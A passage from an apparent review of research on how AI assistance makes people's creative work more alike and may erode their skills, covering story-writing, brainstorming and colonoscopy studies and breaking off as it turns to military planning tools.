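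Evidence can mislead people too, for instance if several findings in favour of pneumonia all reflect the same shadow on the X-ray. A system can also get the evidence wrong or leave out the most important item. Weighing several hypotheses takes more effort than reading one recommendation, so the cost-of-checking model predicts that busy people will take a shortcut, such as choosing the hypothesis with the longest list of supporting evidence.

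The proposal also depends on which hypotheses the person considers. If the system comments only on the ones a doctor enters, it can't help a doctor who never thinks of the right disease. The Oklahoma students would have received evidence about the two or three good parking solutions they had found, but nothing about the ones they had missed. A system could suggest further hypotheses, but these might steer people's thinking much as a recommendation does. Asking for the doctor's own list first would at least show which ideas came from the doctor.

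## Stories and product ideas written with AI

A system that suggests hypotheses may give each doctor ideas they would have missed, but it may also lead all of them to consider the same few. Researchers have studied this mostly in creative work, such as writing stories and inventing products. These tasks have no right answer, so adopting the AI's suggestion isn't an error, but it may make different people's work more alike.

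### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Some people wrote without AI, some could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. About 88% of those who could request an idea did so, and those allowed five requested 2.55 on average. Nobody could copy and paste the ideas.

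Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had used AI. The table compares stories by writers who had access to AI ideas with stories by writers who did not.

| | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to other stories in the same group (100-point scale) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

"Usefulness" here means how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a published book. Readers also found the stories from the five-idea group better written and more enjoyable, but not funnier. The writers rated their own stories about the same with or without AI.

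The least creative writers benefited most from AI ideas. Before writing, participants took a creativity test in which they listed ten words as different from each other as possible. Among low scorers, access to five AI ideas raised the novelty of their stories by 10.7% and the usefulness by 11.5%, which brought them level with the high scorers. The high scorers' stories were already good and hardly changed. Doshi and Hauser found no evidence that AI ideas helped anyone write better stories than the most creative people could write alone.

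Similarity rose by less than one point out of 100, but the scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so the increase was about a tenth of that range. The range depends on the two most extreme stories, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a reader would notice the difference. We do know that access to the AI caused the increase, because the researchers assigned writers to the groups at random.

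Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma. Each writer gets better ratings by using AI, but if they all use it, readers get a narrower range of stories.

### How researchers measure similarity

To compare texts, researchers usually turn each one into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a language model produces. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can serve as the coordinates of an arrow, and the *cosine similarity* of two texts depends on the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For embeddings *a* and *b*,

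cosine similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, none of which has a clear meaning by itself, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose three people write sea stories without help, and the embeddings are (5, 0) for a story about pirates, (3, 4) for one about a shipwreck and (0, 5) for one about a talking whale. All three arrows have a length of 5. The similarity of the pirate and shipwreck stories is (5 × 3 + 0 × 4) / (5 × 5), or 0.6. The similarity is 0.8 for the shipwreck and whale stories and 0 for the pirate and whale stories. The average is 0.47.

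Three other people get ideas from the same AI, and all write about a girl who finds a treasure map. Their embeddings are (4, 3), (4, 3) and (3, 4), so the pairs score 1, 0.96 and 0.96. The average is 0.97, up from 0.47, and this increase in similarity is called homogenization.

Doshi and Hauser used a variant of this method that compares each story with the average embedding of the others in its group. Many researchers instead report variety, calculated as one minus the similarity. Scores also depend on the embedding model, so a similarity of 0.7 in one study may mean something quite different in another.

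Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, note that embeddings mix what a text is about with how it is written, so two stories with the same plot can look different because one is in slang. They therefore used seven embedding models and four measures of wording, and looked for results that held across most of them.

### The brainstorming dispute

Lee and Chung (2024) found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced ideas that judges rated as more creative. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed those ideas and found them less varied as a set. Both results can be right, because ideas can be individually more creative and still be more alike.

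Suppose that readers rate the six sea stories out of ten.

| | Ratings | Average rating | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three unaided stories | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.47 |
| Three stories with AI | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 0.97 |

The AI improved the stories but also made them more alike. Which set is better depends on how it will be used. An editor with room for one story should take the treasure-map story that scored 7, but one putting together a collection might prefer the unaided stories, because a second or third treasure-map story would add very little.

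Variety is useful even to a company that wants only a few winning products, because it usually can't tell in advance which idea will sell. If all its ideas are versions of one product, they may all fail for the same reason.

Studies that only rate each piece of work will miss this loss. That includes the studies of creative tasks in Vaccaro and colleagues' review, where people with AI did slightly better on average.

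### Fixation, and why a shared source matters

Fixation is a likely reason AI ideas reduce variety. In an experiment by Jansson and Smith (1991), designers who saw an example before they started tended to reproduce its features, even ones their instructions ruled out. The Oklahoma students who saw a partner's parking ideas also tended to stay close to those ideas.

AI-generated pictures seem to have the same effect. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024) in which people sketched designs with the image generator Midjourney, with Google Image Search or with no aid. The Midjourney group's designs were less varied and less original than the other groups', and people often imitated elements of the AI's images. The Google group also looked at pictures, so that alone can't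 explain the difference. Perhaps people stayed closer to Midjourney's images because these already looked like answers to the task.

Writers in Doshi and Hauser's study also stayed close to the AI ideas they had seen. Their stories were about four points more similar to those ideas than unaided stories were to a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic.

A group's stories become less varied because many writers take their examples from one source that tends to repeat itself. Fixation alone would not have this effect, since writers stuck on different examples could still produce as varied a collection as ever. In one recent experiment, an AI wrote two stories from the same prompt, with no memory of the first when it wrote the second, and both were about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. Switching to another AI may not help much. *Good human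 thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that different models often give similar answers to open-ended requests and that newer models seem to be converging further.

How much variety a population loses depends on how many people use the AI. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for this. Imagine choosing two people at random from a population in which a share *x* uses the AI. The average difference between their texts is

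variety = (1 − *x*)² × *H* + *x*² × *A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × *M*

where *H* is the average difference between two unaided texts, *A* is the difference between two texts written with AI, and *M* is the difference between one of each. The three terms cover the chances that neither person, both people or only one of them used the AI.

With invented values of 0.5 for *H*, 0.2 for *A* and 0.6 for *M*, variety is 0.50 if nobody uses the AI, 0.52 if a quarter of people do, 0.48 if half do and 0.20 if everyone does. The first users can add variety because their texts are unlike everybody else's. Most of the loss comes later, when two randomly chosen people are likely to have used the same AI. A school or company that tests an AI with a few people could therefore see no loss of variety, or even a gain, and still lose a lot when everyone adopts it.

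Nguyen and colleagues collected 50 texts for each combination of task and way of working. People either proposed scientific hypotheses, for example about why the stars might be disappearing one by one, or wrote very short stories. When all AI users had the same model, variety generally fell as the share of people using it rose, and it fell fastest when they copied the AI's answer. The texts stayed much more varied when the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final text. When everyone worked this way, their hypotheses were more varied than those written without AI, and their stories were only slightly less varied.

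The researchers simulated adoption by mixing texts from separate groups. In real life, people choose whether to use AI, and those who do may already have had more ordinary or more unusual ideas than those who don't.

### Questions instead of answers

If people become fixated on the AI's answers, an AI that asks questions might avoid the problem. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested this with 486 people, who were asked to find a new use for a feature of a car, such as its cameras or speakers. In three groups, people first wrote down their own idea. GPT-4.1 then asked questions about it in one group, suggested improvements in another and rewrote it in the third. A fourth group had an ordinary chatbot and a fifth had no AI. Four people who worked on innovation at a large carmaker rated the final ideas.

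| What the AI did | Average rating | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Asked questions | 2.96 | 0.379 |
| Suggested improvements | 2.78 | 0.333 |
| Rewrote the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 |

Rewriting produced the best-rated and least varied ideas. Questions also improved the ideas, and people's ideas became more varied between their first attempt and final version. One person first thought of using a car's cameras for video calls. When the AI mentioned that such cameras can work in low light and infrared, the person turned the idea into a personal security system.

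As this example suggests, the AI in the question group offered facts and analogies as well as questions, so the experiment can't show that the questions alone made the difference. The question group also worked harder, averaging 60 on a 100-point scale of mental effort, compared with 41 for the rewriting group. In 18 of 20 sampled conversations from the rewriting group, people accepted the AI's version without developing it further.

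Contrary to the researchers' prediction, questions produced no more variety than an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot's results also match neither side of the brainstorming dispute, because its users' ideas were neither better nor less varied than unaided ideas. Maier and colleagues suggest this task was harder than a typical brainstorming exercise, so people needed some skill at prompting to get useful help. They also think some of the variety may have come from ideas that strayed from the task.

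In a second experiment, 640 people invented products for British students that would sell for under £40. Questions again led to better ideas than no AI, and to more variety than having the AI rewrite the idea in one step. But the question group's ideas were clearly less varied than the chatbot group's. Suggestions, which had done poorly in the first experiment, now beat one-step rewriting on variety by 1.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.39 for questions. Having the AI rewrite ideas in several steps, with people choosing between versions, produced about as much variety as questions.

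In both experiments, having an AI rewrite an idea in one step improved the idea and reduced variety more than the other kinds of help did. The experiments don't establish that questions broaden people's ideas and suggestions narrow them.

### Rewards for originality

People in experiments may copy an AI because, unlike novelists or advertising agencies, they have no reason to stand out. Jo and Raghavan tested whether rewards change how people use an AI. In their first experiment, 200 people wrote a short story, and in the second, 400 people wrote a product pitch for a digital camera. Half of the participants had an AI assistant, GPT-5 mini, and had to use it at least once. Among both those with the AI and those without it, half could earn a bonus only if their text was among the most original, while the others could earn one by meeting a standard of technical quality.

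The assistants' first drafts were very alike, and many of the stories started with some version of "I woke up in". Most people asked for a complete draft but usually edited it heavily. On average, the first drafts were 43% more similar to each other than the final texts. Even after editing, texts written with AI were significantly more similar than unaided texts in 19 of the 28 comparisons that used embeddings.

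In the camera experiment, AI users rewarded for originality wrote more varied pitches than AI users rewarded for quality, on six of the seven embedding measures. The difference in the story experiment was mostly in the same direction but was not statistically significant. Rewarding originality did not make AI users' texts as varied as those written without AI in either experiment.

Rewarding originality seems to have worked by making people copy less. In the typical pitch, 67% of three-word sequences came from the AI when people were rewarded for originality, compared with 87% when they were rewarded for quality. In the story experiment, people who copied little wrote stories about as varied as unaided ones. But they chose how much to copy, so they may have had unusual ideas anyway.

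Everyone in the story experiment also had up to five minutes to plan without AI before writing. The AI users' stories still ended up more alike, so a few minutes of independent thought was not enough to prevent homogenization. Texts written for the originality bonus scored somewhat lower on technical quality. The rewards differed in structure as well as aim, since the originality bonus was a competition for a limited number of prizes, and the competition itself may have encouraged people to be different.

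### More than one assistant

A population's work might also stay more varied if its members used different assistants. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) analysed short essays by 247 people who had no AI, one assistant (ChatGPT or Claude), or both at once. When people had both, each assistant had its own role. For a creative essay, for example, one commented on imagination and voice and the other on craft and structure.

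The researchers extracted the main points of each essay and compared them across writers. Average similarity was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was statistically significant, but the difference between one and two was not (p = 0.065), so the experiment doesn't establish that a second assistant reduces similarity. If it does, either the second model or the separate roles could be responsible. Essays improved by about the same amount in both AI groups, but more of the people with two assistants felt overwhelmed or confused.

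Some better evidence supports varying what the AI produces. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), writers got plot ideas from ten different AI personas, and their stories were at least as varied as stories written without AI. Nguyen and colleagues tried a mixture of five models and many personas, and found more variety than with a single model in most of the ways of working they tested. The earlier explanation predicts these results, since people may still fixate on the AI's idea but no longer all fixate on the same one.

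A mixture of people and AI can also produce more variety than either alone. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed stories over repeated rounds in networks of people, AI models or both. The AI-only networks started with the most varied stories and then lost variety. The mixed networks started lower, at about the level of the human ones, and finished with the most varied stories.

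Most of these remedies depend on someone other than the user. A writer who gets a good idea from one chatbot can't tell that thousands of others got a similar one. The company that runs the chatbot can vary the chatbot's ideas across users, but it may have little reason to if each user is already satisfied.

### Was the lost variety worth having?

Losing variety would do no harm if the missing ideas were bad ones. An AI that steered people away from their bad ideas would make their work both better and more alike.

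Moon and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at human ideas that AI rarely produces. They used 8,685 college admissions essays from before ChatGPT, people's suggestions for unusual uses of everyday objects, and advice to a student whose roommate steals food from the pizzeria where they both work. They had GPT-5 mini do the same tasks, then scored each human answer on how far it fell outside the groups that the AI's answers formed. For example, building something and weighing something down are common uses for a brick, while breaking it up to make dye is uncommon.

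The human answers furthest from the AI's were better than the rest on five of nine measures, with no clear difference on the other four. If AI mostly avoids bad ideas, those answers should have been worse. An essay one standard deviation further from the AI's essays scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on creativity, and its author had slightly better test scores and college grades. Advice to the student that was further from the AI's was 0.20 standard deviations more original and about equal in quality.

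This is good evidence that the human ideas AI tends to miss are not simply worse. But the study compared human ideas far from the AI's with human ideas close to them, so it doesn't show that either kind is better than the AI's own ideas. The unusual ideas may also look better than they are, for two reasons. The essays all came from admitted students, so admissions officers had already rejected many weaker ones. And people tend to call an idea original partly because it is uncommon, so the equal ratings for quality are more informative than the higher ratings for originality.

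Moon and colleagues compared 240 people's uses for a brick with the answers of 66 AI models. The human answers included uses well outside the range of the models' answers, even when those were combined. The human uses furthest from the models' answers were also rated as more original.

### Where a person should step in

Anyone who wants to keep human variety has to decide which part of the work to leave to people. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories along a chain of six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. Independent readers rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 7. Stories from all-AI chains, which used the older model GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 5.10 for creativity, compared with 4.35 for stories from all-human chains. The AI stories were less varied, with an average variety score of 0.19, compared with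 0.53 for the human ones.

The researchers then gave people one role in a chain that was otherwise AI.

| Role of the person | Variety of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Writing the first draft | 0.28 |
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Revising | 0.40 |

Stories varied most when people planned or revised them. Drafts written by people also started out varied, but the AI's revisions removed much of that variety. Reviewing added almost no variety, because reviewers could only comment and the AI often didn't act on their comments. This is discouraging for workflows in which the AI does the work and a person checks it at the end.

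Li and colleagues recommend planning as the best compromise, because the stories people revised had the lowest creativity ratings, at 4.54. But creativity ratings did not differ to a statistically significant degree between the four roles, and neither did variety between planning and revising. Revisers also worked on each story twice, while planners worked on each only once. The evidence for choosing planning or revising over reviewing is much stronger than the evidence for choosing between the two.

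The chains also show why an embedding score may not reflect how varied the plots are. When people revised a story, they often cut or transformed parts of the plot, whereas the AI mostly paraphrased and added detail. The all-AI stories became slightly more varied over the two revisions, but their plots hardly changed, so most of the added variety was probably in the wording.

### Varied results and varied options

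These experiments measure how similar people's finished work is, not how many alternatives each person considered. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers who could get up to five AI ideas saw two or three on average, which may well be more plots than they would have thought of alone. Their stories were still more alike than those written without AI.

A similarity score doesn't measure how many options each person or group considered. If a hundred people each act on the first idea that occurs to them, their choices may vary widely even though nobody considered a second option. If a hundred university committees each compare ten ways of easing a parking shortage, they might all decide to improve the buses. That agreement is a good sign if improving the buses really is the best option, but the score could be just as high if every committee had asked the same chatbot and looked no further.

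*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to counting alternatives. Two AI agents tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 teams of researchers had already analysed. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times. Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per attempt and Codex 18, compared with 16 for a sample of the human teams. The agents' choices of method were at least as varied as the researchers', so AI does not narrow the search in every kind of work. But nobody worked alongside the agents, so the study doesn't show whether a researcher given 53 models would weigh them all or just read the conclusion.

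## Skill and creativity after the AI is taken away

Someone who writes with an AI may produce stories that resemble other people's, then go back to writing as before once they stop using it. Saying that the AI eroded their ability is a stronger claim, because it means that using the AI left them less able to work without it.

To show erosion, researchers have to test people without the aid, before and after a period of use, and compare them with people who never had it. Suppose that commuters without an app pick the quicker road on 70 mornings out of 100, and that after a year of using one they manage only 60 without it. If commuters who never had the app also slipped from 70 to 66, perhaps because of new roadworks, the app accounts for six of the ten points:

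erosion = users' loss of unaided skill − non-users' loss over the same period

The formula also gives a loss of ten points if app users stay at 70 while everyone else improves to 80, even though nobody got worse. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of how generative AI affects people's abilities, distinguishes deskilling from *never-skilling*, which is failing to build a skill in the first place.

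Measuring how well people perform alone requires testing them without the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people's scores while using AI overestimated how well they did alone soon afterwards.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from 19 doctors at four Polish centres. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured how often these doctors found adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

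In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. It was available only on some dates, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared the three months before the software arrived with the three months after.

| | Before, no AI | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

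The six-point fall in unaided detection is unlikely to be due to chance alone (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points). The rate fell at all four centres, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

But all 19 doctors worked with the AI, so there is no comparison group of non-users. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that a before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from that of other changes over the same months. One large change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. If the extra patients were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even with no change in the doctors' skill.

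The last column of the table gives some reason to suspect this. Doctors using the AI found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. In 20 randomized trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. Either the Polish doctors had lost so much skill that the AI couldn't make up for it, or there were fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues think lost skill is more likely, and suggest that the trials may exaggerate AI's benefit because the doctors in them had also become worse at working without it.

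They also raise the possibility of *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. At the other three centres combined, the rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a drop that could more easily be due to chance.

Even if the doctors did change, they may not have lost any ability. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking, so the doctors may have searched less carefully when the AI was off. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise spotting growths less and give more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel wall. The Polish study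 didn't measure whether these improved. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say their study offers hypotheses rather than firm conclusions, and call for trials.

### Three years in Japan

A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms. The study covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors, according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates improved, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same.

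This study had no group of doctors without AI either. Doctors might have improved over three years anyway, and perhaps by more. The research team included developers of the software, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes. (The editorial also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, but Budzyń and colleagues report no such result, and all of their doctors were veterans.)

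In February 2026, the journal published an exchange about the Japanese results. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors had found 31 invasive cancers without the AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size, and suggested that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers argued that the cancers were too large for AI to make much difference to finding them, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. They may be right, but such a difference would also be a reason for caution about the study's main result.

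Doctors in both countries kept doing some examinations without AI, so neither study can show what would happen to doctors who always used it. Those doctors would get the least practice working without it.

### Creativity after practice with a chatbot

Creative ability might erode in the same way. Gupta and Shabista (2026) argue in *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis* that discussion of creative AI focuses on what it adds to people's work and neglects how it may reduce their ability. Experiments can test for this loss by taking the AI away.

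Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, had 460 people think of unusual uses for three everyday objects, such as a tire or a bottle. For each object, one group saw seven uses suggested by GPT-4o, another saw seven strategies for thinking of uses, and a third had no help. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and thought of uses for a new object without help.

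On that last object, people who had seen strategies came up with less original ideas than people who had never had help, and each person's ideas were also less varied. People who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ significantly from the unaided group on either measure. All three groups produced about the same number of ideas.

In a second experiment, 640 people worked on puzzles in which they had to find a word that links three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". The AI gave some people answers and others only hints. On two later puzzles without AI, the solve rate of people who had received hints was 10.6 percentage points lower than that of people who had never had help. People who had received answers did about as well as the unaided group.

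This result is odd if people lose ability because the AI does their thinking for them, since we would then expect the people given answers to do worse than those given hints or strategies. The hints and strategies took longer to read, so those groups may have been more tired, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. They may also have been trying to use a method they had only half learned. Only a minute had passed, so either could explain the result without any lasting loss of ability.

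Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, waited longer and tested people beforehand. They randomly assigned 61 students to do creative tasks on five consecutive days, either with ChatGPT or alone. Both groups were tested without ChatGPT the day before, the day after (day 7) and on day 30. The table covers the task of thinking of uses for an object. The objects changed between days, so scores can be compared between groups on the same day but not across days.

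| | Day 1, nobody has ChatGPT | Day 6, one group has ChatGPT | Day 7, nobody has ChatGPT | Day 30, nobody has ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, ChatGPT group | 8.78 | 39.84 | 17.60 | 2.56 |
| Novelty, control group | 7.50 | 14.80 | 13.02 | 2.40 |
| Similarity, ChatGPT group | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Similarity, control group | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Most of the gain in novelty disappeared when students lost access to ChatGPT. The difference on day 7 narrowly missed statistical significance. Liu and colleagues report no difference on day 30, although another of their tables shows a significant advantage for the former ChatGPT users. Either way, the study found no sign that five days of use left students less creative than those who had never used ChatGPT, though it was too small to rule out a modest loss.

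On day 30, the former ChatGPT users' ideas were still more alike than the control group's, and Liu and colleagues report that the difference was highly significant. But there are reasons to doubt this result. The gap between the groups grew from 0.03 on day 7 to 0.06 on day 30, whereas a lingering effect would normally shrink. The 31 people in the ChatGPT group also form 465 pairs, and a test that treats each pair as a separate observation would make the difference look much more certain than it is. Finally, the day-30 task was part of a follow-up survey rather than a laboratory session, so it is harder to be sure that everyone worked alone.

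Lasting similarity is still plausible. Kumar and colleagues also found it after the AI was gone, but only among people who had seen strategies. People who learn a way of searching for ideas from an AI may keep using it. If thousands of them keep using the same one, their ideas would become more alike even if none of them had lost any ability.

### Learning less and losing skill

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people did short mathematics and reading tasks. According to Riva and colleagues, people who lost their AI assistant after about ten minutes solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had one. The effect was strongest among those who had asked the AI for answers rather than hints, the opposite of Kumar and colleagues' result. But people chose what to ask for, and those who chose answers may have been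 less motivated from the start. Losing a helpful tool halfway through a task can also discourage people, which would lower their scores without any loss of skill.

Riva and colleagues also describe a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised their grades in practice sessions by 48%, but they did 17% worse than the control group in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions avoided most of this harm. In another experiment, 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library, and those who had AI scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those who didn't. Both are examples of never-skilling, because the students and developers were learning something new.

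AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who weren't on a test without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of those who used AI worked with it, typically by asking it to explain concepts. The few who had it do the work for them handed in better essays at first, but had lost that advantage when they wrote without AI a week later.

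In one of the few randomized studies to last for months, over 200 chess students trained with AI for 12 weeks, according to INSEAD Knowledge. All of them received tips at key moments, and some could also ask for help whenever they wanted. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that students who could ask for help improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the others. Both groups improved, so this isn't deskilling. The study also can't show how AI compares with ordinary practice, because everyone had some AI.

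A 2026 trial by Autor and colleagues tested 133 patent lawyers. According to its registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (AEA RCT Registry), the lawyers did drafting tasks twice, three months apart, for raters who did not know who had used AI. Riva and colleagues report that AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' while they had it. On a later task without AI, the senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who hadn't, but the juniors showed no average gain. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see why the AI's draft was better than theirs.

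Some workers have kept part of their gains after losing the AI. Riva and colleagues describe 5,172 customer-support agents who resolved 15% more issues per hour with an AI assistant. When the assistant stopped working, they were still more productive than before they had it. Its developers had trained it on the best agents' conversations, so the other agents may have learned from it what to say.

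None of these longer studies found that people ended up worse than they began, so the studies are better evidence that AI can slow learning than that it destroys existing skills. But three months may be too short for an experienced professional to forget much.

### Asking people about their own thinking

Surveys can include people who have used AI at work for much longer. In 2025, Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers. According to Riva and colleagues, those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

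The survey can't show a decline, because it questioned people only once. Workers who report little critical thinking today may have done just as little before they had AI, and people who dislike checking things may be more willing to trust a machine. People can also think less about a task without becoming less able to think. Someone who lets an AI draft a routine email may still read a contract as closely as ever.

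People also judge their own abilities poorly. In Kumar and colleagues' first experiment, people who had seen the AI's ideas found the final, unaided task easier than the other groups did, but their ideas weren't significantly more original. A better study would give workers a task without AI before their employer introduced it and again a year later, and would test workers at the same times in an office that didn't have it yet.

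Research on AI and thinking still depends heavily on self-reports. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 584 studies of harm from digital technology. Only 21 were about AI, and these relied overwhelmingly on self-reports.

### When losing a skill does no harm

People have given up skills before, often without much harm. Many adults who learned long division at school now use a calculator, which leaves them more time for the problem they're trying to solve. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in colonoscopy to calculators and autopilots, and argue that handing over part of a job isn't harmful in itself.

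People can lose a skill without it mattering much. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a three-year study by Dahmani and Bohbot in which people who used satellite navigation more had worse spatial memory (a correlation of −0.68). Even if navigation systems caused the difference, which the correlation doesn't prove, a driver whose phone always works will seldom notice it.

This defence depends on the tool being available and reliable. Suppose a bowel AI flags 90 of every 100 growths and a doctor working alone finds 70. If the doctor accepts everything the AI flags and also finds 70% of what it misses, together they find 97. If years of relying on the AI reduce the doctor's own rate to 50%, together they still find 95, but the doctor working alone finds only 50.

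| Growths found per 100 | Before the doctor's skill declines | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI on | 97 | 95 |
| AI off | 70 | 50 |
| AI on, but the growth is a type it never flags | 70 | 50 |

With the AI on, the doctor's decline means that doctor and AI together miss only two more growths per 100, and they still find far more than the doctor ever did alone. Even if the AI worked only half the time, they would find more growths on average (72.5) than a fully skilled doctor without it (70). Insisting that doctors keep every skill at its old level could therefore do more harm than good.

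The last row is more worrying because the AI seems to be working normally, with nothing on the screen to indicate a problem. In a letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that current AI helps much less with serrated growths, a type that can be hard to see, than with ordinary adenomas. A doctor who waits for the AI to mark something will miss more of these growths. The Polish study left most of them out of its detection rate, so it can't show whether doctors became worse at finding them.

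A calculator rarely makes this kind of mistake, and the person still chooses what to calculate. A chatbot that lists ways to ease a parking shortage also selects which ones to leave out. A person can notice a missing option only if they can think of it themselves. If people get worse at this through lack of practice, they may not realize it, just as the Oklahoma students didn't realize how much they had missed.

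Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular work with the AI switched off and track doctors' performance with and without it separately. This would give doctors practice in finding what the AI misses and produce the repeated measurements of unaided performance that most research on deskilling lacks. Hospitals would still need a comparison group to tell whether the AI caused any decline.

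## Military planning: AI that supplies options and AI that filters them

To avoid missing options, an army commander's staff works out several different plans before the commander chooses one. AI now does part of this work. French and Lindsay, who blamed automation bias for the *Vincennes* shootdown, think AI could give commanders more options. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) warns that AI can remove options before the commander sees them.

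### How a staff develops and compares plans

In the US Army's planning procedure, the staff first studies the mission, the enemy, the ground and the forces available. It then develops several *courses of action*, or outline plans, and plays each one through against the enemy's likely responses. Finally, it compares the plans on criteria such as speed and expected losses, and recommends one. The commander can accept the recommendation, choose another plan or ask for new ones.

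A course of action has to achieve the objective, be feasible with the time and resources available, and gain enough to justify its risks. It also has to differ significantly from the other options. Two plans to cross the same bridge an hour apart would probably be too similar. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) wrote all four requirements into the instructions for COA-GPT, an experimental planning assistant at the US Army Research Laboratory.

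AI can also influence plans before anyone starts writing them. Each staff section keeps a *running estimate*, which turns raw information into a judgement the commander can use (Richards and Arrington, *The Machine Staff*, 2026). If an estimate wrongly lists a bridge as too weak for tanks, nobody will plan to send tanks across it.

### What is documented about planning tools

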